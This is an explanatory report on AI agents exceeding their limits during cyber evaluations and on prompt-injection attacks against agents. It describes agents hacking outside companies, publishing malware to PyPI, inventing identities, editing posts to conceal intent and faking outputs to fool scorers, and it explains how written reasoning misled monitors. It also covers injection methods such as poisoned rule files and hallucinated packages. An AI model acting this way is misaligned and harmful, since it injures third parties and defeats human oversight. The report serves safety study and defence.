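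Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a break-in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the break-in came from its own test until 20 July, while it was investigating an attack by agents on its research systems.

The outside investigation was unusually detailed but had limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at the main days of the attack. They spent six days at the company, which could redact non-public information from their report. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts. They found that at least 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that the agents had faked. All the fakes they noticed were small,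 obvious tests, apparently meant to help fool the scorer, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth was found in August, among records that the search had missed. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same partner, Irregular. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

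In the incident involving the company with the familiar name, Claude Opus 4.7 made the same mistake in four separate runs. The other three incidents each involved a single run.

Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its exercise by publishing a malicious software package for an employee of the fictional target to install. It published the package on PyPI, the real public site from which most Python software comes. It spent most of the session getting a PyPI account. It looked for a phone number to register an email address and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, then found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen real systems installed the package, probably all of them scanners that security companies use to examine new software. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter the live database of the company that ran the scanner. PyPI removed the package within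 an hour.

An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It looked for another target, concluded that the internet it had reached was a replica, and broke into an unrelated company. Later it recognised that the company was real and stopped, which Anthropic took in July as a hopeful sign. But when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 57% chance of still continuing after a hundred. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, some runs might never stop.

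The earliest incident, from January, involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the exercise, but another configuration error had disabled the command for giving up. It tried to end the exercise seven more times. Between attempts, it kept looking for the target, broke into a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

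### Fake identities in AISI's tests

AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

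In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

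Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. The edited posts are a worrying difference, especially because the model that produced them was involved in one of those incidents. AISI says it can't yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Use one specified flaw | Find a hidden text, with no stated limits on where | Solve a cyber range, with no ban on approaching outsiders |
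| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got past the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Filters against hacking | Off | Off | Off |
| Main action | Attacked Hugging Face | Attacked several outside organisations | Tried to plant code in a real project |
| Known harm | Stolen credentials, private data and code | Stolen credentials, exposed personal data, a deleted account | None found |
| Discovery | Nine days after agents first reached Hugging Face's credentials | Up to seven months later, in old records | Three days after the first action |

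Other companies have had similar incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reports an incident that Meta confirmed. According to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026), Google's models entered three companies' systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testers had seen its models exceed the limits of their tests. AISI may be one of these testers, since it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

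### How Anthropic tested its first explanation

In July Anthropic largely accepted the models' written claims that they believed the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. It then tested those claims by cutting off a transcript partway through, editing the evidence the model could see and letting the model continue. It repeated this many times to count how often each edit changed what the model did.

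Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's run from a point just before the agent committed to publishing the package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model's output identified it as real, or considered that it might be, from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and it still looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of those replays.

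Anthropic also showed individual outputs from the session, without the rest of it, to other copies of Mythos 5. They judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified signs of a real system in only about 1% of its actions. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the model had been told that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to doubt signs that it did, and nobody had asked it directly whether each output was real.

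Based on these and other results, Anthropic concluded in September that the models had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. The evidence for recklessness is stronger because it rests on what the model did when its stated belief changed. It is much less clear whether the model was dishonest. It admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was private (27% against 13%), and tools that translate its internal activity into text found weak signs of doubts it had not written down. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone.

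In the replays, a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. An instruction given at the start of a session of nearly 2,000 actions may therefore have little effect by the end.

Replays start from a transcript that already contains bad behaviour, so Anthropic also built simulated exercises from scratch. In one, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, respectively.

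This is a large improvement on Mythos 5 but not on the earlier Opus 4.7 (22%) and Opus 4.6 (21%), so Mythos 5 looks like an outlier rather than part of a steady trend. The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the AI model that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

### Set-up, task or model

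Anthropic's models reached the internet because of a faulty set-up, but this kind of fault explains much less about the other cases. OpenAI's agents had to break through restrictions, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. All 122 AISI runs had this access, and 112 of them produced no unsanctioned action.

Impossible tasks explain more. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This may be partly because agents worked longer on the unsolved tasks. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the longer they worked, and an agent with an unsolvable task has no reason to finish early.

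Anthropic tested the effect of an impossible task more directly by replaying the research model's session with an added instruction that let it end a broken exercise without penalty. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 would probably also have harmed nobody if its command for giving up had worked.

However, AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions even in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. Behavior also varies widely between models under the same conditions. At AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The nine runs were not independent, because some agents reused what others had left behind, but the gap between models was just as striking in Anthropic's simulated exercise, where Claude Sonnet 5 acted harmfully in only 12%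 of runs.

Such differences suggest that training matters, and both companies found signs of this. OpenAI found that its research model had increasingly probed its surroundings for shortcuts during training and had earned rewards for doing so. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released a version trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now calls this decision a mistake. Anthropic later trained a copy from the same midpoint in training with more of these exercises. The copy's median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4 for the released model.

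To separate the explanations, testers would need to run several models through the same exercise and change one condition at a time, such as whether the task is solvable, whether the instructions state which systems are off limits, or whether the agent may give up. If clear, solvable tasks stopped the violations in every model, the tasks would be the main cause. If Mythos 5 still committed violations under conditions where Sonnet 5 did not, the cause would be the model.

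In OpenAI's tests, its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the harness and standing instructions used in its products. This shows that the models' surroundings matter a lot, but it doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the instructions. It also doesn't rule out that the models were partly at fault, since Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it had recognised as real. The best current explanation is that impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look elsewhere and their training affected how far they would go.

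### How often agents cheat

All of these agents were looking for a way to pass a test, so ordinary cheating may be an early sign of the same problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), a public record of the security company's own tests, compares how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so cheating rates can differ widely between models from the same developer.

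Anthropic has some evidence that cheating and attacking are connected. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its released models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in exercises that encourage cheating carried it out in 38% of runs. One experiment can't establish that a model's score on Gray Swan's tracker predicts its behaviour in a hacking test. A count of cheats also doesn't distinguish copying a public answer from breaking into a company to find one, and models may behave better when they recognise a test.

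Even a low rate of cheating can matter once agents share a message board, because a single agent's discovery can help hundreds of others.

### What testers have changed

OpenAI stopped using ExploitGym and began moving its tests into more isolated sandboxes. It now requires that models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have their written reasoning monitored during all training and testing with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule addresses the failure of 27 June, when people received an alert but let the test continue. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

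Anthropic's results suggest that monitors should not rely on an agent's written reasoning alone. One of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. The same monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. OpenAI's agents were easier to catch from their reasoning because they often wrote openly that they were breaking the rules. A monitor that judges actions both with and without the reasoning would cover both cases.

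Anthropic has added monitors that halt a test when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and it has set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without filters. Its pre-release tests now include an exercise with no permitted solution. AISI will no longer grant internet access by default, is building monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that its exercises are solvable as intended. However, a sealed network is a less realistic test of what an attacker could do. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, and AISI plans to work with METR on a review of its own.

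### From tests to ordinary use

The incidents are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would attack a stranger's systems. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was one run in 12, nearly 2,000 times as high, though AISI also counted failed attempts. Such a large gap between tests of the same kind suggests that the rate depends heavily on the exercise. Unlike the testers, customers rarely ask for a cyberattack, and released models come with filters that Anthropic says would have blocked its three main incidents. The runs in Anthropic's incidents also lasted 10 to 34 hours, while a typical turn in Claude Code takes less than a minute.

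But some of the conditions are common outside tests. Many agents have internet access and credentials, and customers sometimes give them jobs that can't be done. Anthropic also tested agents on ordinary software and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Converting such figures into a rate for ordinary use requires knowing how often real jobs create the same conditions. If one job in 100 did, to use an invented number, and an agent overstepped in 15% of those, it would overstep in 15 of every 10,000 jobs. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its simulated hacking exercise arise in real use.

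## Experiments on hijacking agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face and other organisations did so without outside interference, but an outsider can also turn an agent against its user by planting instructions in text the agent will read. The best models now ignore almost all known attacks of this kind, though attackers who adapt their methods still succeed in many test scenarios. The only defences that can plausibly guarantee protection restrict what an agent may do with untrusted text, which can also make the agent less useful.

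### Why the attack works

Ordinary software keeps commands separate from data. If a customer types a database command into a web shop's search box, well-written software searches for a product with that name. Mostafavi (2026) explains in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that agents lose this separation because natural language is their input, their program and the way their parts communicate. The model therefore has to determine which text to treat as instructions.

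Researchers distinguish direct injection, where the user tries to override the developer's rules, from indirect injection, where the injected instruction is in material the agent retrieves. NIST also calls indirect injection "agent hijacking".

Hijacking an agent is worth an attacker's effort because the agent has powers the attacker lacks. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a "confused deputy", a program that gets its powers from two parties and can't tell whose it is using. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan et al., 2026) applies this idea to coding agents, which act for both their owner and whoever wrote the text they last read. Hardy's remedy was to make whoever requests an action supply the permission for it. Under that rule, the stranger who asked the web shop's agent for the database password wouldn't get it, because they have no right to it. But the rule is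 hard to apply to an agent, because a tool call doesn't record which sentence prompted it.

### Three things together

In an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, an assistant summarises its user's email. An attacker sends an email with hidden text telling the assistant to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. Like the theft of the web shop's database password, this attack requires untrusted text, access to a secret and a way to send data out.

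Removing any one of these prevents the theft. An assistant that opens only messages from trusted colleagues never reads the text, unless someone has broken into a colleague's account. An assistant without access to old messages has nothing to forward. One that can only write on its user's screen may produce a strange summary, but it can't send the messages to anyone. The ability to send data out is the easiest to overlook, because an agent without an email tool can still do it by opening web pages or publishing code.

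Attackers can sabotage an agent that reads untrusted text and can make changes, even if it has no secrets to leak. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario from a public contest in which a planted email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Nothing secret left the mailbox, but the user would have missed the deadline.

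### Where a coding agent meets a stranger's text

Coding agents consult web pages for documentation and read bug reports to find out what to fix. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed hidden instructions that people had planted on GitHub, testing them offline on five current models. Some were in comments that a web page doesn't display but a model still reads, and some imitated notes from a project's maintainers. Four of the models resisted. A small, fast model followed the instructions in about one case in five, mostly when sorting new bug reports. Developers tend to choose such models for agents that run on every new report, so the most vulnerable model is often the most exposed to planted instructions.

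Attackers can also put instructions in code comments, descriptions of proposed changes and the output of programs. Rule files, which set out a project's conventions for agents, are harder to defend because agents are supposed to obey them. Training a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't help if the harness presents the attacker's text as a legitimate instruction, so the project's owner has to control who can edit the file.

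Tool descriptions and add-on skills have the same problem. An agent chooses tools by reading their names and descriptions, usually without proof of who wrote them. Hegelich and colleagues note that a supplier can make a harmless tool malicious after people have installed it. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that a user adds to teach an agent a particular job. A malicious skill is a supply-chain attack on everyone who installs it.

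Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Thinker to Society* that text planted in an agent's memory can lie dormant and get past filters that check only the current exchange. Memory can also fail without an attacker. Li and colleagues describe harnesses that drop the user's safety instructions when summarising a long session to save space.

Attackers can also hijack an agent through the software packages it installs. Programmers build on packages from public registries, and a model sometimes writes the name of a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one and fill the package with malicious code. The next agent that invents the name will then install the attacker's package. This attack needs no planted text, so filtering what the agent reads can't stop it. Restricting the agent to a list of approved packages can prevent the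 attack, but somebody has to maintain the list.

Attackers can also plant text in an agent's rule files to make it replace a popular package with an invented one. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), this attack succeeded on 31% to 59% of tasks in Claude Code and on up to 98% in Cursor. It worked less well in large projects, perhaps because the planted text made up a smaller part of what the agent read. These rates don't measure how often agents invent package names without an attack.

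### The same model in different harnesses

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot on five real codebases. Each test loaded a poisoned rule file, gave the assistant an ordinary programming task and recorded the commands it ran. Across 314 planted texts, attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The underlying models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old.

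The harness has a large effect on how often attacks succeed. *CARI* (2026) tested attacks that inject instructions while an agent is working. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 98.0% of attacks succeeded in a bare research harness and 58.7% in Claude Code. With GPT-5.4-mini, 84.7% succeeded in the research harness and 61.3% in Codex. Claude Code and Codex blocked every attempt to add an attacker's login key but no attempt to collect the computer's network address. The blocked attacks tended to use openly suspicious commands, so the products may have reacted to the wording of the commands rather than their aim.

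Codex did worse in *Beyond the Payload* (2026), which put the planted text in a project's test files and asked agents to run the tests. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time in Codex and 11.8% in OpenCode, another coding harness, so a company can't judge its risk from the model alone. Codex alerted the user in only about one run in ten.

### Public contests

Early benchmarks used fixed sets of attacks. InjecAgent, from 2024, has more than 1,000 cases built from 17 tools a user might need and 62 an attacker might misuse, according to *SkillShield* (2026). Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 followed the planted instructions 24% to 47% of the time. But developers can train against a fixed set, and attackers keep inventing new methods, which contests pay people to find.

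*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest with almost 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. When the organisers reused a selection of the attacks, ten tries broke most models in nearly every type of test.

In the 2026 contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on coding agents succeeded less often (2.5%) than attacks on agents with other tools (4.8%).

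The drop from 27.1% to 3% doesn't measure progress, because the second contest used different models and tasks and required concealment. In some ways it was also easier for attackers than a real attack would be, since participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. However, they had only one turn, so they couldn't build up an attack gradually.

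Successful attacks often worked on other models too. The 44 attacks in the organisers' selection that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 had success rates ranging from 44% to 81% across all the other models. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. Practising in private on a weak open-weight model may therefore not prepare attackers well for the strongest models.

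### What a 1% success rate means

An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once grows with repeated attempts, just as small error rates compound over many actions. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Measurements for Opus 4.5 in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* show that real attempts are not independent.

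| Attempts | Success if attempts were independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if attempts were independent, because some targets are easy to hijack and others almost never are. An attacker who has failed fifty times is probably facing a hard target, so the next fifty attempts are less likely to succeed than the first fifty were. Assuming independent attempts therefore overestimates the risk to a single well-protected agent.

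A low success rate per agent doesn't help defenders much when an attacker can reach many agents. One email sent to 1,000 assistants, each with a 1% chance of obeying it, hijacks ten on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If all the assistants use the same model and harness, the outcomes will tend to be correlated, so most such emails may hijack none and a rare one may hijack hundreds.

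### Training and filters

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted their methods to each one. For most of the defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The simplest of these defences change only the prompt. One marks the trusted text, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both need almost no extra resources, and they kept the attacker's success rate as low as 1% on a standard set of attacks, but the rate was above 95% against adaptive attacks. Training an open-weight model on examples of attacks did no better, with a success rate of 2% for the standard attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

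Attackers in these tests had a lot of computing power and, for some defences, feedback such as a filter's confidence score. Few real attackers would have that much help, but the tests show that a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence that a defence is secure.

Developers have since trained their models against attackers that keep learning. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker it built, GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that indirect attacks by GPT-Red succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, an 18-fold reduction. On a Gray Swan benchmark of contest attacks, the chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two tests count successes differently, but one would expect a smaller gain on the benchmark if training helps most against the kind of attacker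 the model trained with.

Anthropic reports that attackers had a 0.3% chance of hijacking Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts on the coding part of Gray Swan's benchmark. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. With 200 attempts at each scenario, this attacker hijacked Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40.

Training can also make a model stop working when it encounters an attack. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, one Claude model returned no answer in 22 of 43 runs. Stopping prevents the theft, but it still lets a stranger do some damage by halting a company's agent with a bug report. Other models did better by completing the task and warning the user about the planted text.

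Input filters look for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Nasr and colleagues tested four such filters. Adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office procedure, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate messages.

Filters can make even a well-trained model harder to hijack. With Anthropic's filters inspecting tool results, Gray Swan's attacker hijacked Fable 5.1 in 18 scenarios instead of 31, and 2.05% of its attempts succeeded instead of 9.26%. Gray Swan didn't adapt its attacker to the filters, so these figures don't show how well the filters would work against someone who had studied them.

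Cruder filters can be more reliable but lose useful information. Removing hidden comments stopped all the GitHub attacks in the replay, but it also removed any legitimate instructions that a project keeps in such comments. An attacker who knows about this filter can put the malicious instructions in visible text instead.

### Asking the user

Requiring user approval can stop a hijacked agent if the harness enforces it and the user understands the request, but it takes time, and users soon stop reading frequent requests. A planted instruction can also make a harmful action look like a normal part of the job. In the 2026 contest, the harmful actions were all related to the agent's task, such as adding a backdoor (a hidden way in) while fixing a bug.

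Reading an agent's final message is a poor way to detect hijacking. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its final message passed the contest's tests about half the time, and those tests always included checking that the message concealed what had happened. For Opus 4.5, the rate was about a quarter.

OpenAI tested a policy that tells its models when to ask for approval, using workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The policy reduced unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. These tasks tested carelessness more than hijacking. An attacker who knows about such a policy could try to make the model not ask for approval, so a harness that blocks the action until the user approves it is safer.

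### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Some designs assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, so they limit what the fooled model can do. In CaMeL, which Hegelich and colleagues cite, one model plans the steps from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only supply values for the plan, such as a date or a name. Ordinary software tracks where each value came from and checks whether it may go where the plan would send it.

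In the email example, the plan would be to read the new messages and show a summary. The hidden text could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a step that forwards messages, however persuasive it was. If the user had asked the assistant to reply to an address given in an email, the software would also have to check the reply's contents.

This is much harder for a coding agent, which often can't know its next step until it has read an error message or opened a file. Hegelich and colleagues tested a simple lock that restricts an agent once it has handled untrusted material. The lock blocked 10 of 12 ordinary jobs that began with a bug report. Their own system separately tracks how trustworthy and how sensitive each piece of information is. In the same test, it allowed all 12 jobs and stopped all 12 multi-step attacks.

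Twelve jobs are too few to show that the system would work in a real company. In a larger test, the system's fixed rules stopped 93.9% of attacks before its designers revised the rules, and blocked none of 120 harmless actions. An AI judge stopped every attack, but only by refusing almost everything, including 98.3% of the harmless actions. The judge was a very small model, so this result is weak evidence about the stronger classifiers that companies use.

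A mathematical guarantee covers only what its designers included. Hegelich and colleagues offer formal proofs for their design, but the first version of the rules missed about one in 16 attacks. Errors in the surrounding software can make a sound design fail, and a false bug report can lead an agent to write a bad fix using only permitted actions.

### Can anyone solve the problem?

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The same article reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards in place. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers had a 2.0% chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 attempts. After Gray Swan added hundreds of newer attacks, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. Other changes to the test may explain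 part of this rise, but it is consistent with the view that defences appear strongest against attacks their developers already know.

Willison (2026) discusses an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to make it reveal a secret. Willison accepts that such attacks have become much harder but still advises against systems in which one success could cause irreversible damage. If the attempts were representative of future attacks, 6,000 failures would suggest a success rate below about 0.05%, but a future attacker may try something that none of the participants did. The success rate also depends on the task. VentureBeat reports that when the same model controlled a computer through the screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised this to 78.6%.

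OpenAI's pessimism is compatible with the claims of guarantees by design. OpenAI is pessimistic about models that read untrusted text and decide what to do in the same stream, because no amount of testing can rule out an undiscovered attack on them. The guarantees come from taking some of those decisions away from the model. Researchers don't yet know how much useful coding work remains possible under such limits. To find out, they would have to run these designs on hundreds of real programming jobs while skilled attackers who know the designs try to break them.

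### Do more capable models resist better?

Across the models in the 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that capability, measured by a science test, correlated only weakly with attackers' success (−0.31), a result that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Results are also mixed among models from the same developer, as these success rates per attempt show. The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

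| Test | More capable model | Less capable model |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 contest | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 1.3% |
| OpenAI's indirect attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 2.94% |
| Gray Swan's attacker on coding tasks, without filters | Claude Fable 5.1: 9.26% | Claude Sonnet 5: 0.3% |

The ranking of models can reverse between tests. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark of contest attacks, but Gray Swan's trained attacker hijacked Fable 5.1 more than three times as often per attempt as it hijacked Opus 5. Li and colleagues found similar disagreement when they ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks, only some of which concerned hijacking.

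Greater capability could help a model recognise a suspicious request, but it could also help it carry out a complicated planted instruction correctly. The results suggest that resistance to hijacking depends more on how developers train a model than on its general ability. Newer models are much harder to hijack, probably because developers now train them specifically to resist it. Attackers also benefit from better models, since automated attackers such as GPT-Red are language models.

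## Attacks on agents in everyday use

Criminals have used other people's AI tools to steal credentials since at least August 2025. In October 2026, a company's own AI tool played some part in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In most documented cases, ordinary security failures also let the attackers in, and the AI tool's contribution to the damage was small or is unknown.

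The public record contains far fewer attacks with real victims than demonstrations. The experiments on Cursor, Copilot and Codex harmed nobody, and the instructions that people had hidden on GitHub show that attacks were attempted, but not that any succeeded. Of the 72 harmful incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues collected, only ten involved an attacker.

### Malicious packages that gave orders to AI tools

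Nx is a free tool for building large software projects, with about 6 million installs a week. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of it, which stayed available for four hours. According to *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the Nx team's account, an automated check on proposed changes could run a stranger's text as a command, and the attacker used this flaw to steal the token for publishing new versions.

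On each computer that installed a malicious version of an Nx npm package, a script collected credentials and posted them publicly under the victim's GitHub account. The script also looked for command-line AI tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and prompted any it found to search the computer for files worth stealing. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, call this one of the first documented supply-chain attacks to abuse such tools.

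This was hijacking, since an outsider used the victims' own agents against them, but it wasn't prompt injection. The script was already running on each victim's computer, so it could give the agent an order as the user would, and it tried to switch off the agent's permission checks. Training the model to ignore instructions in data doesn't help against this attack or against a poisoned rule file.

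The AI search worked badly. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the attack exposed more than 2,000 working credentials from over 1,700 users. Wiz examined more than 1,000 of these cases. About half the victims had at least one of the AI tools, but some tools weren't set up properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and default limits on which folders Gemini could read blocked almost a quarter of its searches. The tools helped steal files in under a quarter of all cases, and these were often just harmless Nx files. Wiz found fewer than 100 working credentials among 20,000 stolen files. If the other victims were similar, the AI search found fewer than 170 of the 2,000 credentials, and the ordinary script found the rest.

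The attacker rewrote the instructions at least twice during the attack. One version told the agent that it was doing authorised security testing. This led to refusals, although GTG-1002 later succeeded with a similar cover story.

Someone then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 6,700 private code repositories from at least 480 accounts, and Wiz found thousands more working credentials in them. Almost 90% of the stolen tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the first postings. isotope13's *Nx Build "s1ngularity" Supply Chain Attack* adds that an Nx extension for a popular code editor exposed more people, because it fetched the latest version of Nx during those four hours.

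Members of the public alerted the Nx team, which could see that the packages lacked the usual proof of where they had been built. This account is among the best supported here, because the maintainers and several security firms examined the same packages and the stolen data was public. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) instead dates the attack to mid-September and blames a deceptive email to package maintainers. The maintainers' version is more convincing because they traced the attack back from the stolen token, and Okta may have confused two attacks.

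### Fake AI tools

Other criminals used AI tools as bait. Anthropic describes websites that offered cheap access to leading models and asked visitors to install a program, often disguised as a well-known harness such as Claude Code. The program sent the attacker every credential and login session on the computer. If the victim noticed and reset a key, the program sent the new one too.

GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold customers what they believed was discounted access to Claude. It sent their requests to a different model, stole their Anthropic logins and sold the logins to other resellers. Customers who got reasonable answers had little reason to suspect anything.

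A fake harness is even more dangerous than a malicious add-on skill for a real one, because there is no real harness to refuse an action or ask the user about it. Anthropic does not say how many victims there were. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access*, Anthropic cancelled the stolen Claude sessions that it knew about, removed saved payment methods and refunded the extra charges. The malware stays on the computer until the owner removes it, so it can steal the next session as well.

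### Gateways, test systems and personal agents

LiteLLM is software that lets an application use models from many companies through one interface, so it often holds keys for several of them. Anthropic saw multiple attackers use prompt injection against services built on LiteLLM to extract the keys those services used for their paying customers. Anthropic doesn't say how many services lost keys.

In the clearest known theft by prompt injection, a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, stole credentials from a company that sells AI services. The criminal planted instructions in material processed by the company's automated evaluation sandbox, which caused the sandbox to disclose its credentials, including live keys from several AI providers. The sandbox may have isolated the programs inside it from other machines, but this gave little protection because the sandbox also contained the keys to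 those machines.

GTG-50020 immediately used the stolen keys to continue attacking the company and others. In a later campaign, it tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It never got the access it wanted to an unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of these attacks succeeded in other ways.

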